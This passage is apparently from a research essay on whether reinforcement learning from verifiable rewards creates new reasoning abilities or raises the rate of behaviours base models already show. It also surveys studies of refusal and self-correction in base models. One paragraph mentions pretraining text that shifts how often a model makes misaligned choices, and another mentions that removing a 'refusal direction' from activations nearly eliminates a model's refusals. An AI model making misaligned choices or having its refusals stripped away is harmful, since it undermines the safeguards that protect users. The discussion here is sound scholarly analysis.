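On boundary prompts, ordinary GRPO lowered coverage at 256 samples by 39 percentage points, averaged over three training runs. Zhou then tried a method that first draws eight answers from the base model. If any is correct, the prompt gets normal GRPO training. If none is, training penalizes the model for moving away from the base model on that prompt. With this method, coverage on boundary prompts rose by about 2 points. It also scored higher than ordinary GRPO on single samples for the Omni-MATH test problems,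 29.0% to 25.1%.

Part of the benefit could come simply from training less on hard prompts. One control applied the same kind of protection to a random 70% of prompts, about the share that the method protects, and boundary coverage fell by 24 points. Choosing the prompts by their base-model successes therefore seems to matter, although this control was run only once. Zhou measured the results of training but didn't track when the rare solutions disappeared, so the proposed mechanism is partly an inference.

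The counts of lost prompts are harder to interpret. Zhou reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary prompts that the base model had solved, and that the protective method lost 91. But an appendix gives only 201 such losses for GRPO across all classes, including boundary prompts, so the two GRPO figures can't describe the same set of prompts.

Even a well-measured exposure threshold indicates only whether direct reinforcement on a given prompt is likely, not whether RLVR will teach the behavior. A model may sample one success and gain little from it, particularly if the success was a lucky guess. It may also learn a behavior it never sampled on that prompt, as the graph-coloring results suggest.

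### A rate reliable enough for use

Someone who needs one dependable answer needs a much higher rate. Dragoi and colleagues measure this with Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a proportion τ of its samples. For T problems with success rates p_1 to p_T,

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p_i ≥ τ) / T

Cover@t measures the fraction of a benchmark's problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least t. Codex's success rates on three example problems were 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, so its Cover@0.8 is 1/3, its Cover@0.1 is 2/3 and its Cover@0.001 is 1.

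Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ. For one problem with success rate p, calculus gives

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ from 0 to p of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) dτ

The integral adds up a weight, k(1 − τ)^(k−1), for every threshold τ that the problem passes. Averaging over problems replaces "passes or doesn't" with the share of problems that pass, which is Cover@τ:

pass@k = ∫ from 0 to 1 of k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

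The weights add up to 1, and the weighted average threshold is 1/(k + 1). At k = 1, all thresholds count equally, so the average is one half. The average falls to about 0.1% at k = 1,024 and about 0.012% at k = 8,192. 95% of the weight falls below roughly 3/k, the same as the detectability cutoff. For AIME with 8,192 samples, 99.97% of the weight falls below the guessing rate of one in 1,000.

Dragoi and colleagues use two imaginary models to show that pass@k can hide how reliably a model solves problems. Model A solves each problem on half its attempts. Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but A's pass@10 is 99.9% and B's is still 50%. If a problem counts only when the model solves it on at least 80% of attempts (τ = 0.8), A scores 0% and B scores 50%.

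They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement learning methods. For OMEGA, they trained on five kinds of math problem and tested on versions outside the training distribution. For Reasoning Gym, they trained on simple equations and polynomial multiplication, then tested on integration. The figures are percentages.

| Model | OMEGA, τ = 0.2 | OMEGA, τ = 0.8 | Integration, τ = 0.2 | Integration, τ = 0.8 |
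|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 14.9 | 1.1 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 22.7 | 12.0 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| GSPO | 20.3 | 15.4 | 57.7 | 48.0 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 13.7 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| KL-Cov | 33.6 | 23.3 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 20.9 | 11.9 | 51.7 | 34.0 |

On OMEGA, the starting checkpoint loses almost all its coverage at the higher threshold, while GRPO keeps about half of its own. The checkpoint's coverage is much steadier on integration, so the checkpoint isn't unreliable on every task. The best method can also change with the threshold. On integration, GRPO leads at τ = 0.2, but KL-Cov, which is designed to keep the model's outputs from becoming too uniform, leads at τ = 0.8. GRPO-Unlikeliness, which gives extra reward for correct answers to which the model assigns low probability, does worse than the starting checkpoint on integration at both thresholds.

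The checkpoint's apparent lead at large k can also disappear when even a small share of the samples must be correct. On the out-of-distribution test for one OMEGA probability task, it clearly beat the trained models with a large sampling budget. It still did well when Dragoi and colleagues set the required share below 1%, but its coverage had dropped sharply at 2.5%.

A fairly high τ can still be below the guessing rate. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a random guesser is right 25% of the time, so its Cover@0.2 would be 100%. A researcher also needs enough samples to tell whether a problem's true success rate is above or below τ. With 100 samples and a true rate of 20%, the measured rate will typically be off by about four percentage points.

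The reliability a user needs depends on whether they can recognize a right answer. With a proof checker, a success rate of 1% may be good enough, because 299 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof. Without one, the user needs a much higher rate. Kenny points out that he can pick a card that is either red or black from a pack, but he can't pick a red one on request. Similarly, producing a set of answers that contains the right one is different from giving the right one when asked. Even a high success rate per step can be too low for a long task. If a job has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job only 36% of the time.

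### One rate under four thresholds

Suppose a base model solves a particular AIME problem in 0.2% of its samples, and someone asks whether the ability to solve it is present.

| Threshold | Required rate | Result at p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Better than random integers | above 0.1% | present |
| Detectable in 128 samples | about 2.3% | absent |
| Detectable in 8,192 samples | about 0.037% | present |
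| 95% chance of a success in one training visit, 8 rollouts | about 31% | absent |
| 95% chance of a success in 200 visits, rate unchanged | about 0.19% | present |
| Correct in at least a fifth of samples | 20% | absent |

Each row is about a different sense of "present", so the results don't contradict each other. A researcher who drew 128 samples would have a 23% chance of seeing the behavior. A long RLVR run would probably produce it, unless updates on other problems made it rarer first. A student who wanted the answer would get nothing useful from the model. Even a student who could check each attempt would do better to try all 1,000 integers, because the model would need about 1,500 samples for a 95% chance of success.

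The conclusion in the first row is also the easiest to overturn. If the model gives this problem's answer to 1% of unrelated problems, its 0.2% rate on this problem is worse than guessing.

### Are the cutoffs arbitrary?

A rise from 0.19% to 0.20% would move a prompt from Zhou's "out of reach" class to "boundary" even though nothing important changes in the model, so someone could object that any such line is arbitrary. Zhou accepts that the class limits aren't fundamental constants, and says that part of the evidence needed to support the account is that its results hold under nearby cutoffs.

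The objection is right that the exact cutoff is arbitrary, but the success rate isn't. Once the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule for a success are fixed, the rate is a fact about the model under those conditions. Philosophers face a harder version of this problem with human abilities. On some accounts, whether a person "can" do something depends on the context in which someone says so, and critics find it implausible that people's abilities should depend on the interests of whoever is talking about them. With a language model, the speaker's interests can determine the cutoff, but they don't change the success rate.

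The greater danger is choosing the cutoff after seeing the results. A researcher who has seen one success in 1,024 samples can choose 0.05% and call the behavior present, or 1% and call it absent. Writing down the cutoff before sampling prevents this. The cutoff should be based on the question being asked. Someone planning an RLVR run can calculate it from the number of rollouts and visits, and someone deploying a model can calculate it from the harm an error would do and the effort checking would take. If the dispute is about whether training made a behavior more frequent, the researcher can compare the rates before and after training and may not need a cutoff.

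For a whole benchmark, the researcher can also publish Cover@τ for every τ, with the guessing rate marked on the graph. A reader who prefers a different cutoff can then find the result for it, which a single summary number would not allow. Dragoi and colleagues also measure the area by which one model's curve lies above another's, counting only the thresholds at which it leads. In their example, model A is better for τ up to 0.5 and model B is better above that, and each leads by an area of 0.25. With n samples per problem, the curve is unreliable below about τ = 3/n, because a problem with a success rate that low can easily show no successes by chance. A single problem has no curve, so the researcher should report its estimated rate with an interval.

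## From a base-model rate to a claim about pretraining

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 0.1% of its samples, and the post-trained model solves it in 90%. In the RLVR dispute, one side could cite this result to show that the base model could already solve the problem, and the other to show that it hardly ever did. They can agree on both rates and still disagree about where the ability came from, because "it comes from pretraining" can mean at least three things.

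### Three claims about pretraining

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Pretraining made the behavior possible | The base model shows it more often than guessing would, and a similar model without the relevant training text does not |
| Pretraining made the behavior findable by later training | The same post-training produces it from this base model, but not from one with different pretraining |
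| Pretraining explains how often the final model shows the behavior | The final rate changes when pretraining changes, and stays about the same when post-training changes |

A softmax model gives every output a positive probability, so "possible" has to mean possible at some stated rate. The base model's 0.1% success rate supports that claim if guessing would do much worse. It also suggests RLVR could find the behavior, since a long training run would probably sample a solution at that rate. But it doesn't explain the 90% success rate after post-training, because different post-training might have left the same base model at 0.1%.

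Researchers can test the claim about frequency without pretraining a model, because many groups have post-trained the same base models. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained the Guru models with RLVR on 92,000 problems from six fields. They compared Guru-7B with three models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B.

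| Model | Focus of training | MATH500 | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guru-7B | six fields, including logic puzzles | 77.3 | 39.4 |
| General-Reasoner-7B | science and mathematics | 70.4 | 0.07 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | mathematics | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| SimpleRL-7B | mathematics | 87.0 | 0.6 |

A Zebra puzzle gives clues about a row of houses and asks who lives where, and partly correct answers get partial credit. Guru's training data included such puzzles. Models with the same pretraining scored from below 0.1 to 39, so pretraining alone can't explain Guru's score. Their MATH500 scores are much closer together, which is consistent with the base model playing a larger role in mathematics, although all four training runs included some mathematics.

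### Which model the samples came from

A claim about pretraining needs samples from a base model, but many of the best-known comparisons sampled other kinds of models. Yue and colleagues sampled base models for mathematics, but for programming they followed other groups in starting from models that had already been post-trained, because reinforcement learning straight from a base model tends to be unstable for programming. One was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which had been trained to follow instructions. The other was a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model that had itself been trained with reinforcement learning.

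Wu and colleagues also started most of their comparisons from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, although they label these models "base" in their tables. Dragoi and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If one of these models solves a problem once in 1,000 samples, the ability may come from pretraining or from instruction training. In a distilled model, it may even come from DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, passed on through the R1 answers the model was trained on.

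This matters because post-training with examples can raise coverage. Yue and colleagues found this for distillation. Wu and colleagues found it when they trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, one with worked solutions and the other with DAPO, an RLVR algorithm. With 256 samples per problem, training on worked solutions raised coverage from 50% to 63% on AIME 2025 and from 63% to 67% on Minerva, and didn't lower it on any of the six benchmarks. DAPO lowered coverage on Minerva to 55%. Someone who sampled only the copy trained on worked solutions would have credited pretraining with solving some problems that this base model hadn't solved in 256 tries.

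A post-trained checkpoint's failures are also poor evidence about pretraining. The DAPO copy failed on 34 Minerva problems that the base model solved. If a later training run restored those solutions, they would look new in a comparison with the DAPO copy.

A base model may have had more than one kind of pretraining. Developers often add mid-training, a later phase in which the model still learns to predict text, but from narrower or higher-quality data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suggest that mid-training helps explain why Qwen models gain more from reinforcement learning than Llama models. A Qwen base model's success may therefore come more from its mid-training data than from ordinary web text.

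### Leaked answers

A base model can also solve a problem because its training text contained the answer. Contest problems and their solutions spread online soon after each contest, so this is a serious possibility for benchmarks such as AIME 2024.

Cheng and colleagues found a sign of memorized answers while choosing training problems. They ran a weaker and a stronger Qwen model 16 times on each candidate problem and removed those that the weaker model solved more often than the stronger one. Many of the removed problems had wrong answers in the answer key. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the weaker model had memorized the faulty questions and answers from its training data, since sound reasoning wouldn't lead to a wrong answer. They didn't measure this, and the weaker model was an instruct model, so it could have seen the problems after pretraining.

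A memorized answer does come from pretraining, but it isn't evidence of reasoning. Memorization also makes later training look less important. Suppose a base model solves a leaked problem in 5% of samples and an equally hard new problem in 0.1%, and training raises both rates to 90%. The gain is 18-fold on the leaked problem and 900-fold on the new one. Researchers can reduce the risk of memorization by using problems published after the model's training data ended, changing the numbers in old problems, or inventing tasks that no training text could contain.

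### The rate before and after training

A rise from 0.001 to 0.9 is a 900-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, this is

log2(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 9.8 bits

Each bit is one doubling of the success rate. If one in 1,000 answers in a large pool of base-model answers is correct, discarding half the pool, but only wrong answers, doubles the share of correct ones. Reaching 90% takes about 9.8 such halvings, or 9.8 bits. The number of bits therefore measures how strongly training selected for success, compared with the starting model under the same prompt and sampling settings.

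The 9.8 bits from later training don't determine its share of the credit, because the number of bits from pretraining depends on what the base model is compared with. Consider two tasks with the same success rates before and after later training. If the task is an AIME problem, guessing random integers also succeeds at a rate of 0.001, so pretraining would have contributed nothing and later training would account for 100% of the total. If the task is to write one fixed string of 100 tokens, random typing succeeds at a rate of about 2.5 × 10^-518, so pretraining would have contributed about 1,710 bits and later training would account for 0.6% of the total.

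The credit for the 90% success rate is hard to divide between pretraining and reinforcement learning because each could be given nearly all of it. The success rate would be 0.1% without reinforcement learning. Without pretraining, the network would produce gibberish, and reinforcement learning would almost never have a correct answer to reward.

The ratio is also only as precise as the base rate. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 samples, the 95% interval for its rate is consistent with a gain of anywhere from 160-fold to 36,000-fold (7.3 to 15.1 bits). If it never succeeds in 1,000 samples, they give only a lower limit of about 300-fold on the gain.

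### Ten additions in a row

When a task has many steps, a modest improvement on each step can look like a new ability. Suppose a base model adds two five-digit numbers correctly 35% of the time, and training raises this to 99.98%. The base model needs about 20 samples to have the same chance of producing at least one correct answer as the trained model has in one try.

Now suppose the task is to do ten such additions in one answer, with no mistakes. If errors are independent, the base model succeeds with probability 0.35^10, which is about 0.0028%, or once in 36,000 samples. The trained model succeeds with probability 0.9998^10, or 99.8%. For the base model to match this, k has to satisfy

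1 − (1 − 0.35^10)^k ≥ 0.998

which takes about 225,000 samples. A researcher who drew 1,024 would see no success 97% of the time and might conclude that training had created the ability. Yet training only made each addition more reliable. Anyone who could check the sums separately could ask the base model for each one 20 times, and those 200 short answers would include all ten correct sums with the same 99.8% probability.

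The gain is about 1.5 bits for one addition and 15 bits for ten. The training is the same in both cases, so the number of bits depends on how many additions the researcher includes in one task.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The tasks used four algebraic systems with unfamiliar rules, so the models couldn't have memorized the answers. GRPO training used only single operations, while the tests chained together two to five. After training, the models could solve some chains that had seemed out of reach. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on the whole chain, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. These results support a middle position in the RLVR dispute, in which training strengthens skills the model already has, which makes longer tasks feasible.

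### Evidence that training extends reach

Cheng and colleagues compared pass@k curves for Guru and its base models, which had no post-training. On AIME 2024, the curves for the 7-billion-parameter models crossed at k = 64, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. At 32 billion parameters, Guru stayed ahead of its base model throughout. On Zebra puzzles, both Guru models solved more puzzles than their base models could. Guru-7B's coverage leveled off at around 32 samples, but Guru-32B's was still rising at the largest k tested.

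Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may discover more when the base model is stronger. The evidence from larger models is mixed, though, since Yue and colleagues found that a 32-billion-parameter base model did overtake its trained version. The two groups used different training data and sampling settings. Cheng and colleagues set top-p to 0.7, which removes far more unlikely tokens than the 0.95 used by Yue and colleagues. They also found that a higher temperature or top-p increased coverage at large k, so the gap between the 32-billion-parameter curves might differ under other settings.

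Tool use may offer more room for improvement than mathematics. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, studied models that answer questions by searching a small set of documents. Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with up to T rounds of searching per attempt. It matters most for "bridge" questions, such as what nationality a film's director is, where the model must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality. If each attempt allows only one search, extra attempts can't make up for the missing second search.

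Researchers used 200 questions to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one with GRPO and one with expert demonstrations. They tested each version on 100 bridge questions, with 64 attempts per question and up to five searches per attempt.

| Model | Questions solved | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 77 | – | – |
| Expert demonstrations | 73 | 3 | 7 |
| GRPO | 81 | 5 | 1 |

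With one attempt per question, GRPO's success rate was 33.5%, slightly below the starting checkpoint's 36.3%. GRPO led only when both models had more attempts, the reverse of the usual pattern in mathematics. But that lead comes from only six questions whose outcome changed, five gains and one loss. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between GRPO and training on demonstrations is stronger. GRPO solved nine questions that the demonstration-trained model missed, while the reverse happened on only one. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

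### Two results for AceReason

Two groups made almost the same comparison on one model and got different results. In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained AceReason-Nemotron-7B from a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, first on mathematics problems and then on programming problems. They tested it on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming contest problems that a model is very unlikely to solve by guessing. AceReason scored about 10 percentage points higher than its starting checkpoint at every k from 1 to 1,024.

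Wu and colleagues sampled the same two models 2,048 times per problem. On v6, the starting checkpoint solved 64.1% and AceReason solved 63.4%. On v5, an earlier set, the starting checkpoint solved 62.8% and AceReason solved 62.5%.

The extra samples alone are unlikely to explain the difference. If a model's first 1,024 samples on a problem all fail with probability q, doubling the number of samples raises its chance of at least one success by q − q². This gain is at most 25 percentage points, which it reaches only when the per-sample success rate is about 1 in 1,500. For the starting checkpoint to gain 10 points from one doubling, at least 40% of the problems would need to contribute, even if all of them had that success rate. AceReason would also have to gain almost nothing. This is possible, but the gap would have to change suddenly after staying about the same for ten doublings.

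The main sampling settings don't explain the conflict either. Both groups used a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 32,768 tokens. They may have used different prompts, different ways of extracting the program from an answer, or different tests, and weak tests distort results most at large k. The problem sets may differ too. Wu and colleagues' counts for v5 add up to 323 problems, while Yue and colleagues describe a v5 set of 279 problems that covers nearly the same dates as Chen and colleagues' version.

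The cause remains unknown. The two groups could narrow it down by exchanging their saved outputs and running both sets of tests on all of them. Until then, AceReason's lead is reasonable evidence that RLVR expanded the range of problems the model can solve within 1,024 samples, but it needs independent replication. The lead is over a distilled model, so even if confirmed, it wouldn't measure what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining alone.

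### Outside the model at any budget

Chen and colleagues also say that training allowed AceReason to solve "previously unsolvable" problems. They counted 30 problems on v5 and 23 on v6 that the starting checkpoint had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Those failures are weak evidence that the checkpoint couldn't solve the problems, as with the four AIME problems that were later solved with more sampling.

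Zhai and colleagues say that their GRPO model solves questions that lie outside the starting checkpoint's abilities "at any sampling budget", but the largest budget they tested was 64 attempts per question. If the starting checkpoint had a 1% chance of solving each of ten questions on any one attempt, it would fail all 64 attempts on about five of them.

Zhai and colleagues treat a short run of failures as a probability of zero. People who say that the base model would eventually produce a solution make the opposite mistake of treating any positive probability, however small, as an ability, and in both cases the success rate is missing.

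Their formal definition makes the problem worse because it counts a question as within a model's abilities if the chance of success is above zero as k goes to infinity. Without truncated sampling, the starting checkpoint already meets that standard for every question whose answer fits within the length limit, so no training could count as expanding its abilities. Their analysis of how the trained model works also points to a change in rates, since they conclude that GRPO shifted probability toward search strategies the starting checkpoint already used, without adding many new ones.

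Wang and colleagues make a similar mistake with the algebra tasks. They call a model "fundamentally devoid" of a capability if exhaustive sampling finds no solution, and they treat 128 samples as exhaustive. In their own example, a task has five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it completes the task in 0.24% of samples. This model would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 samples, and would need about 1,230 samples for a 95% chance. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* more carefully describes pass@256 as a proxy for the limit of what a model can solve.

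### Experiments that change the pretraining

Sampling a finished base model can't show what would have happened if its pretraining had been different. To find out, researchers have to pretrain several models on different data and give them all the same post-training.

Zhang and colleagues did this with models of 100 million parameters and computer-generated arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear as a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included one kind of story with problems of up to 20 operations. A second kind appeared only in two-operation problems, and its share of the data varied between models. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning on both kinds of story.

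When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the trained model could solve even 20-operation problems of that kind within 128 samples. Lucky answers can't explain this, because Zhang and colleagues counted a solution only if every step was right. The result is direct evidence that pretraining can make a behavior findable. The pretraining examples of the second kind contained only two operations, so pretraining can contribute the parts of a skill even when the data has no examples of the full skill.

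In another experiment, pretraining included problems of 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved single-sample accuracy on such problems but not pass@128. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, provided that it used problems only slightly harder than those from pretraining. This could explain part of the wider dispute, because Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, while many of the studies that found larger gains used unfamiliar puzzles.

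In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small model on letter strings with simple replacement rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for shrinking a string to a target letter within 256 tokens. On the harder puzzles, applying one rule at a time takes too many tokens. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest puzzles with 1,024 samples each, so its average success rate on them was probably below 1 in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve puzzles of this difficulty within 16 samples.

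It did so by merging steps. If one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the trained model could go directly from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no merged steps. Training therefore supplied a shorter method, but the length limit is essential to the result, because with more tokens the base model might have solved the same puzzles one rule at a time.

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied how often shrinking steps followed one another in the pretraining data. Models that had seen more of these runs learned to merge steps sooner and used merged steps more often. A control model that saw about as many shrinking steps, but fewer in a row, learned much less. The arrangement of the steps in pretraining therefore affected what reinforcement learning could find.

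They repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 57 of 160 circuits with 16 samples, all of them too long to simplify one step at a time within the token limit. The starting checkpoint rarely solved any, even with 1,024 samples. But that checkpoint had already been fine-tuned on worked examples of the individual steps, so this test shows what reinforcement learning can build from skills learned in fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

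Such control is practical with small models and artificial tasks, but the 1% figure may not carry over to large models trained on web text. An easier option is to apply the same post-training to several existing base models, as Wang and colleagues did with Llama, Qwen and Gemma. A difference in the results would suggest that the starting models matter, but it wouldn't show which feature is responsible, because the models differ in size, design and data. Giving one model extra training text avoids most of this problem. Zhang and colleagues describe a separate 2025 study (also by a Wang and colleagues) that gave Llama models mid-training on structured reasoning data. After reinforcement learning, these models performed about as well as stronger Qwen models.

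The experiment by Tice and colleagues on text about AI has the same structure at a larger scale, and the gap in misaligned choices remained after identical post-training. This supports the claim that pretraining affects how often a final model shows a behavior. Sampling from a single base model could not have established that.

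## Testing claims about refusal, self-correction and other conduct

Many different sentences can refuse a request, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer, which most outputs miss. A loose definition of refusal would also count "I'm sorry to hear that" or "I don't understand the question". A base model that rambles will eventually write something that counts as a refusal, whatever the prompt.

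If a base model refuses a request for a pancake recipe in 3% of samples, there is about a 95% chance that it will refuse at least once in 100 samples. It would be true to say that the model "would eventually refuse", even though these refusals have nothing to do with harm. A useful test needs a definition of the behavior that many outputs would fail to meet, a rate, and a comparison with prompts where the behavior would be out of place. The comparison serves the same purpose as the guessing baseline in mathematics.

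### Refusal

*Base LLMs Refuse Too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and a chat model built from each on 100 harmful requests. Each model gave one answer per request, using greedy decoding, and an answer counted as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused an average of 3% of harmless requests.

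The gap between these rates, 48% and 3%, is good evidence that the base models' refusals depend on the request. But the 48% is the share of requests refused, not how often a model would refuse any one of them. We can't tell from a single greedy answer whether the model would refuse a request in 60% of random samples or in 99%.

The harmless requests came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so they probably differ from the harmful ones in topic as well as harmfulness. A model that refused every request mentioning poison would do well on this comparison. A stricter test would pair requests like "How can I poison my neighbor's dog?" and "How can I tell if my dog has eaten poison?" and compare the two refusal rates. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to study refusal in Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training.

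The prompt format can matter as much as the request. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues reported that Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labeled the two speakers, and 100% when it also described a helpful and polite AI assistant. Some of the refusals were "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed not to understand or be able to help. A model that answered every request this way would also score 100%, and the comment gives no figure for harmless requests that could rule this out.

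Another commenter suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". If so, a refusal rate partly measures which character the prompt suggests, as the persona account of Marks and colleagues would predict. Kissane and colleagues used a slightly different format for each model, partly because Gemma's base model repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in its usual chat format. They warn against relying heavily on the exact rates. A better design would fix several formats in advance and report refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests for each, since picking the format with the most refusals would bring back the problem of searching for a prompt.

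### Base models that have read chatbots

A base model may refuse because its training text contained chatbot refusals. To check this, Kissane and colleagues tested LLaMA 1, whose web data dates from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and its answers spread across the web. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests. It gave short, blunt refusals, unlike the long, moralizing ones from its chat version. Chatbot transcripts therefore don't seem necessary for a base model to refuse, though they could explain why newer base models sound so much like chat models when they refuse.

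They also compared how refusal works inside the models. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average internal activations on 32 harmless instructions from its average on 32 harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations of the Qwen and Gemma base models nearly eliminated their refusals, and directions taken from the chat models worked on the base models too. This suggests that chat training strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. Removing the direction did not stop LLaMA 1's refusals, so chat training may have changed more in that model. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference.

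Other data choices make recent base models hard to interpret. Commenters pointed out that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and that Qwen2's developers had added instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) tested three newer base models on 200 harmful requests and reports that a Qwen model refused 97.5% of them, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. Because these rates differ so much, anyone making a claim about what "base models" do when asked for help with a crime has to say which model they mean.

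Models trained only on old text would be a cleaner control. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several, including TypewriterLM, whose text ends in 1913, and Talkie-1930, which has 13 billion parameters. If the base version of such a model refused harmful requests more often than similar harmless ones, chatbot transcripts could not be the cause. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the training text would also lack the idea of an AI assistant.

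### Self-correction

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution to recheck a step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, became known for an "aha moment" in which it seemed to learn this habit. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same habit in base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base.

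They gave each model 500 MATH questions and sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures, for 40,000 responses per model. They searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", had GPT-4o-mini judge them too, and combined the two methods to reduce false alarms. They counted a question if at least one of its eight responses contained self-reflection.

This measure is pass@8 with self-reflection in place of a right answer, so a question counts if at least one of its eight responses contains self-reflection. If 5% of responses did, about 34% of questions would count. For DeepSeek-V3-Base, the paper plots the number of such questions and prints a few examples, including one with the words "Wait, I'm overthinking". This is more evidence than a single chance example, but it doesn't give the share of responses that contain self-reflection, which is needed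 for a comparison with R1-Zero.

The result also depends on which words researchers count. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list because it caused too many false alarms. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, mainly tracked "wait" and found no instance of it in 424,454 tokens from the Qwen2.5-32B base model. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models used "check again" and "re-evaluate" more than other families did. The two findings can both be right because they count different expressions.

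Even a carefully chosen phrase can be a misleading sign of self-correction. Liu and colleagues print a response that includes the instruction to increase k "and check again", which is a step in a search rather than an expression of doubt. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) comes closer to the usual meaning of self-correction by counting "backtracking" only if the model identifies an error and explicitly revises its method.

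### Whether the words go with better answers

A model can write "wait" and then carry on with the same mistake. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 responses from R1-Zero to each question that had prompted self-reflection, then compared the accuracy of responses with and without it. On nearly half of the questions, the responses with self-reflection were no more accurate. This result is about the trained model, not the base model. It also can't show that self-reflection is useless, because a model may recheck its work mostly when a solution is already going badly.

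Accuracy can also rise while a model almost never writes "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word stayed nearly absent in 17 of the runs. In one of these 17, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, and the trained model wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens.

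To test whether mistakes prompt a model to write "wait", Kou and colleagues took partial solutions and made a copy of each with one arithmetic error. They had the OLMo-3 base model continue both versions. It wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the versions with an error and 19.9% of those without. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. The error-free versions are a control, like harmless requests in a test of refusal. Without them, the 47.1% would overstate the effect of the errors. The test doesn't measure how often the model then fixed the error.

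OLMo-3 also shows why "the base model already does it" can be a weak claim about pretraining. The model wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the main pretraining stage, and 4.03 times after mid-training on data that included reasoning traces. The finished base model's habit therefore probably comes more from those traces than from ordinary web text.

In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, Shah, Rushton and colleagues (2025) tracked self-correction during pretraining. They tested 40 partially trained checkpoints of OLMo-2 on six sets of questions. Each prompt contained a chain of reasoning with a mistake, followed by "Wait,". The mistake came either from another source or from the model's own earlier attempt.

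The headline figures are close to the trivial claim. Of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set, 231 showed "at least one instance" of recovery from planted mistakes, and 154 showed at least one of recovery from the model's own mistakes. The planted version of GSM8K has 9,070 items, so a checkpoint that recovered on one item in 3,000 would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. The definition of reflection is also loose, because it counts any right answer, including a lucky guess that never mentions the mistake.

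The rates in the same paper are much better evidence. For planted mistakes on GSM8K, both accuracy and the share of outputs that openly acknowledged an error rose with the amount of pretraining, each with a correlation of 0.84. For the models' own mistakes, open acknowledgment was still strongly correlated with pretraining (0.75), but accuracy was only weakly correlated (0.26). The accuracy figure is noisy because the second comparison uses only 68 to 140 questions per model size, limited to those that every checkpoint of that size had got wrong. Still, models seem to learn to acknowledge their mistakes more easily than to correct them.

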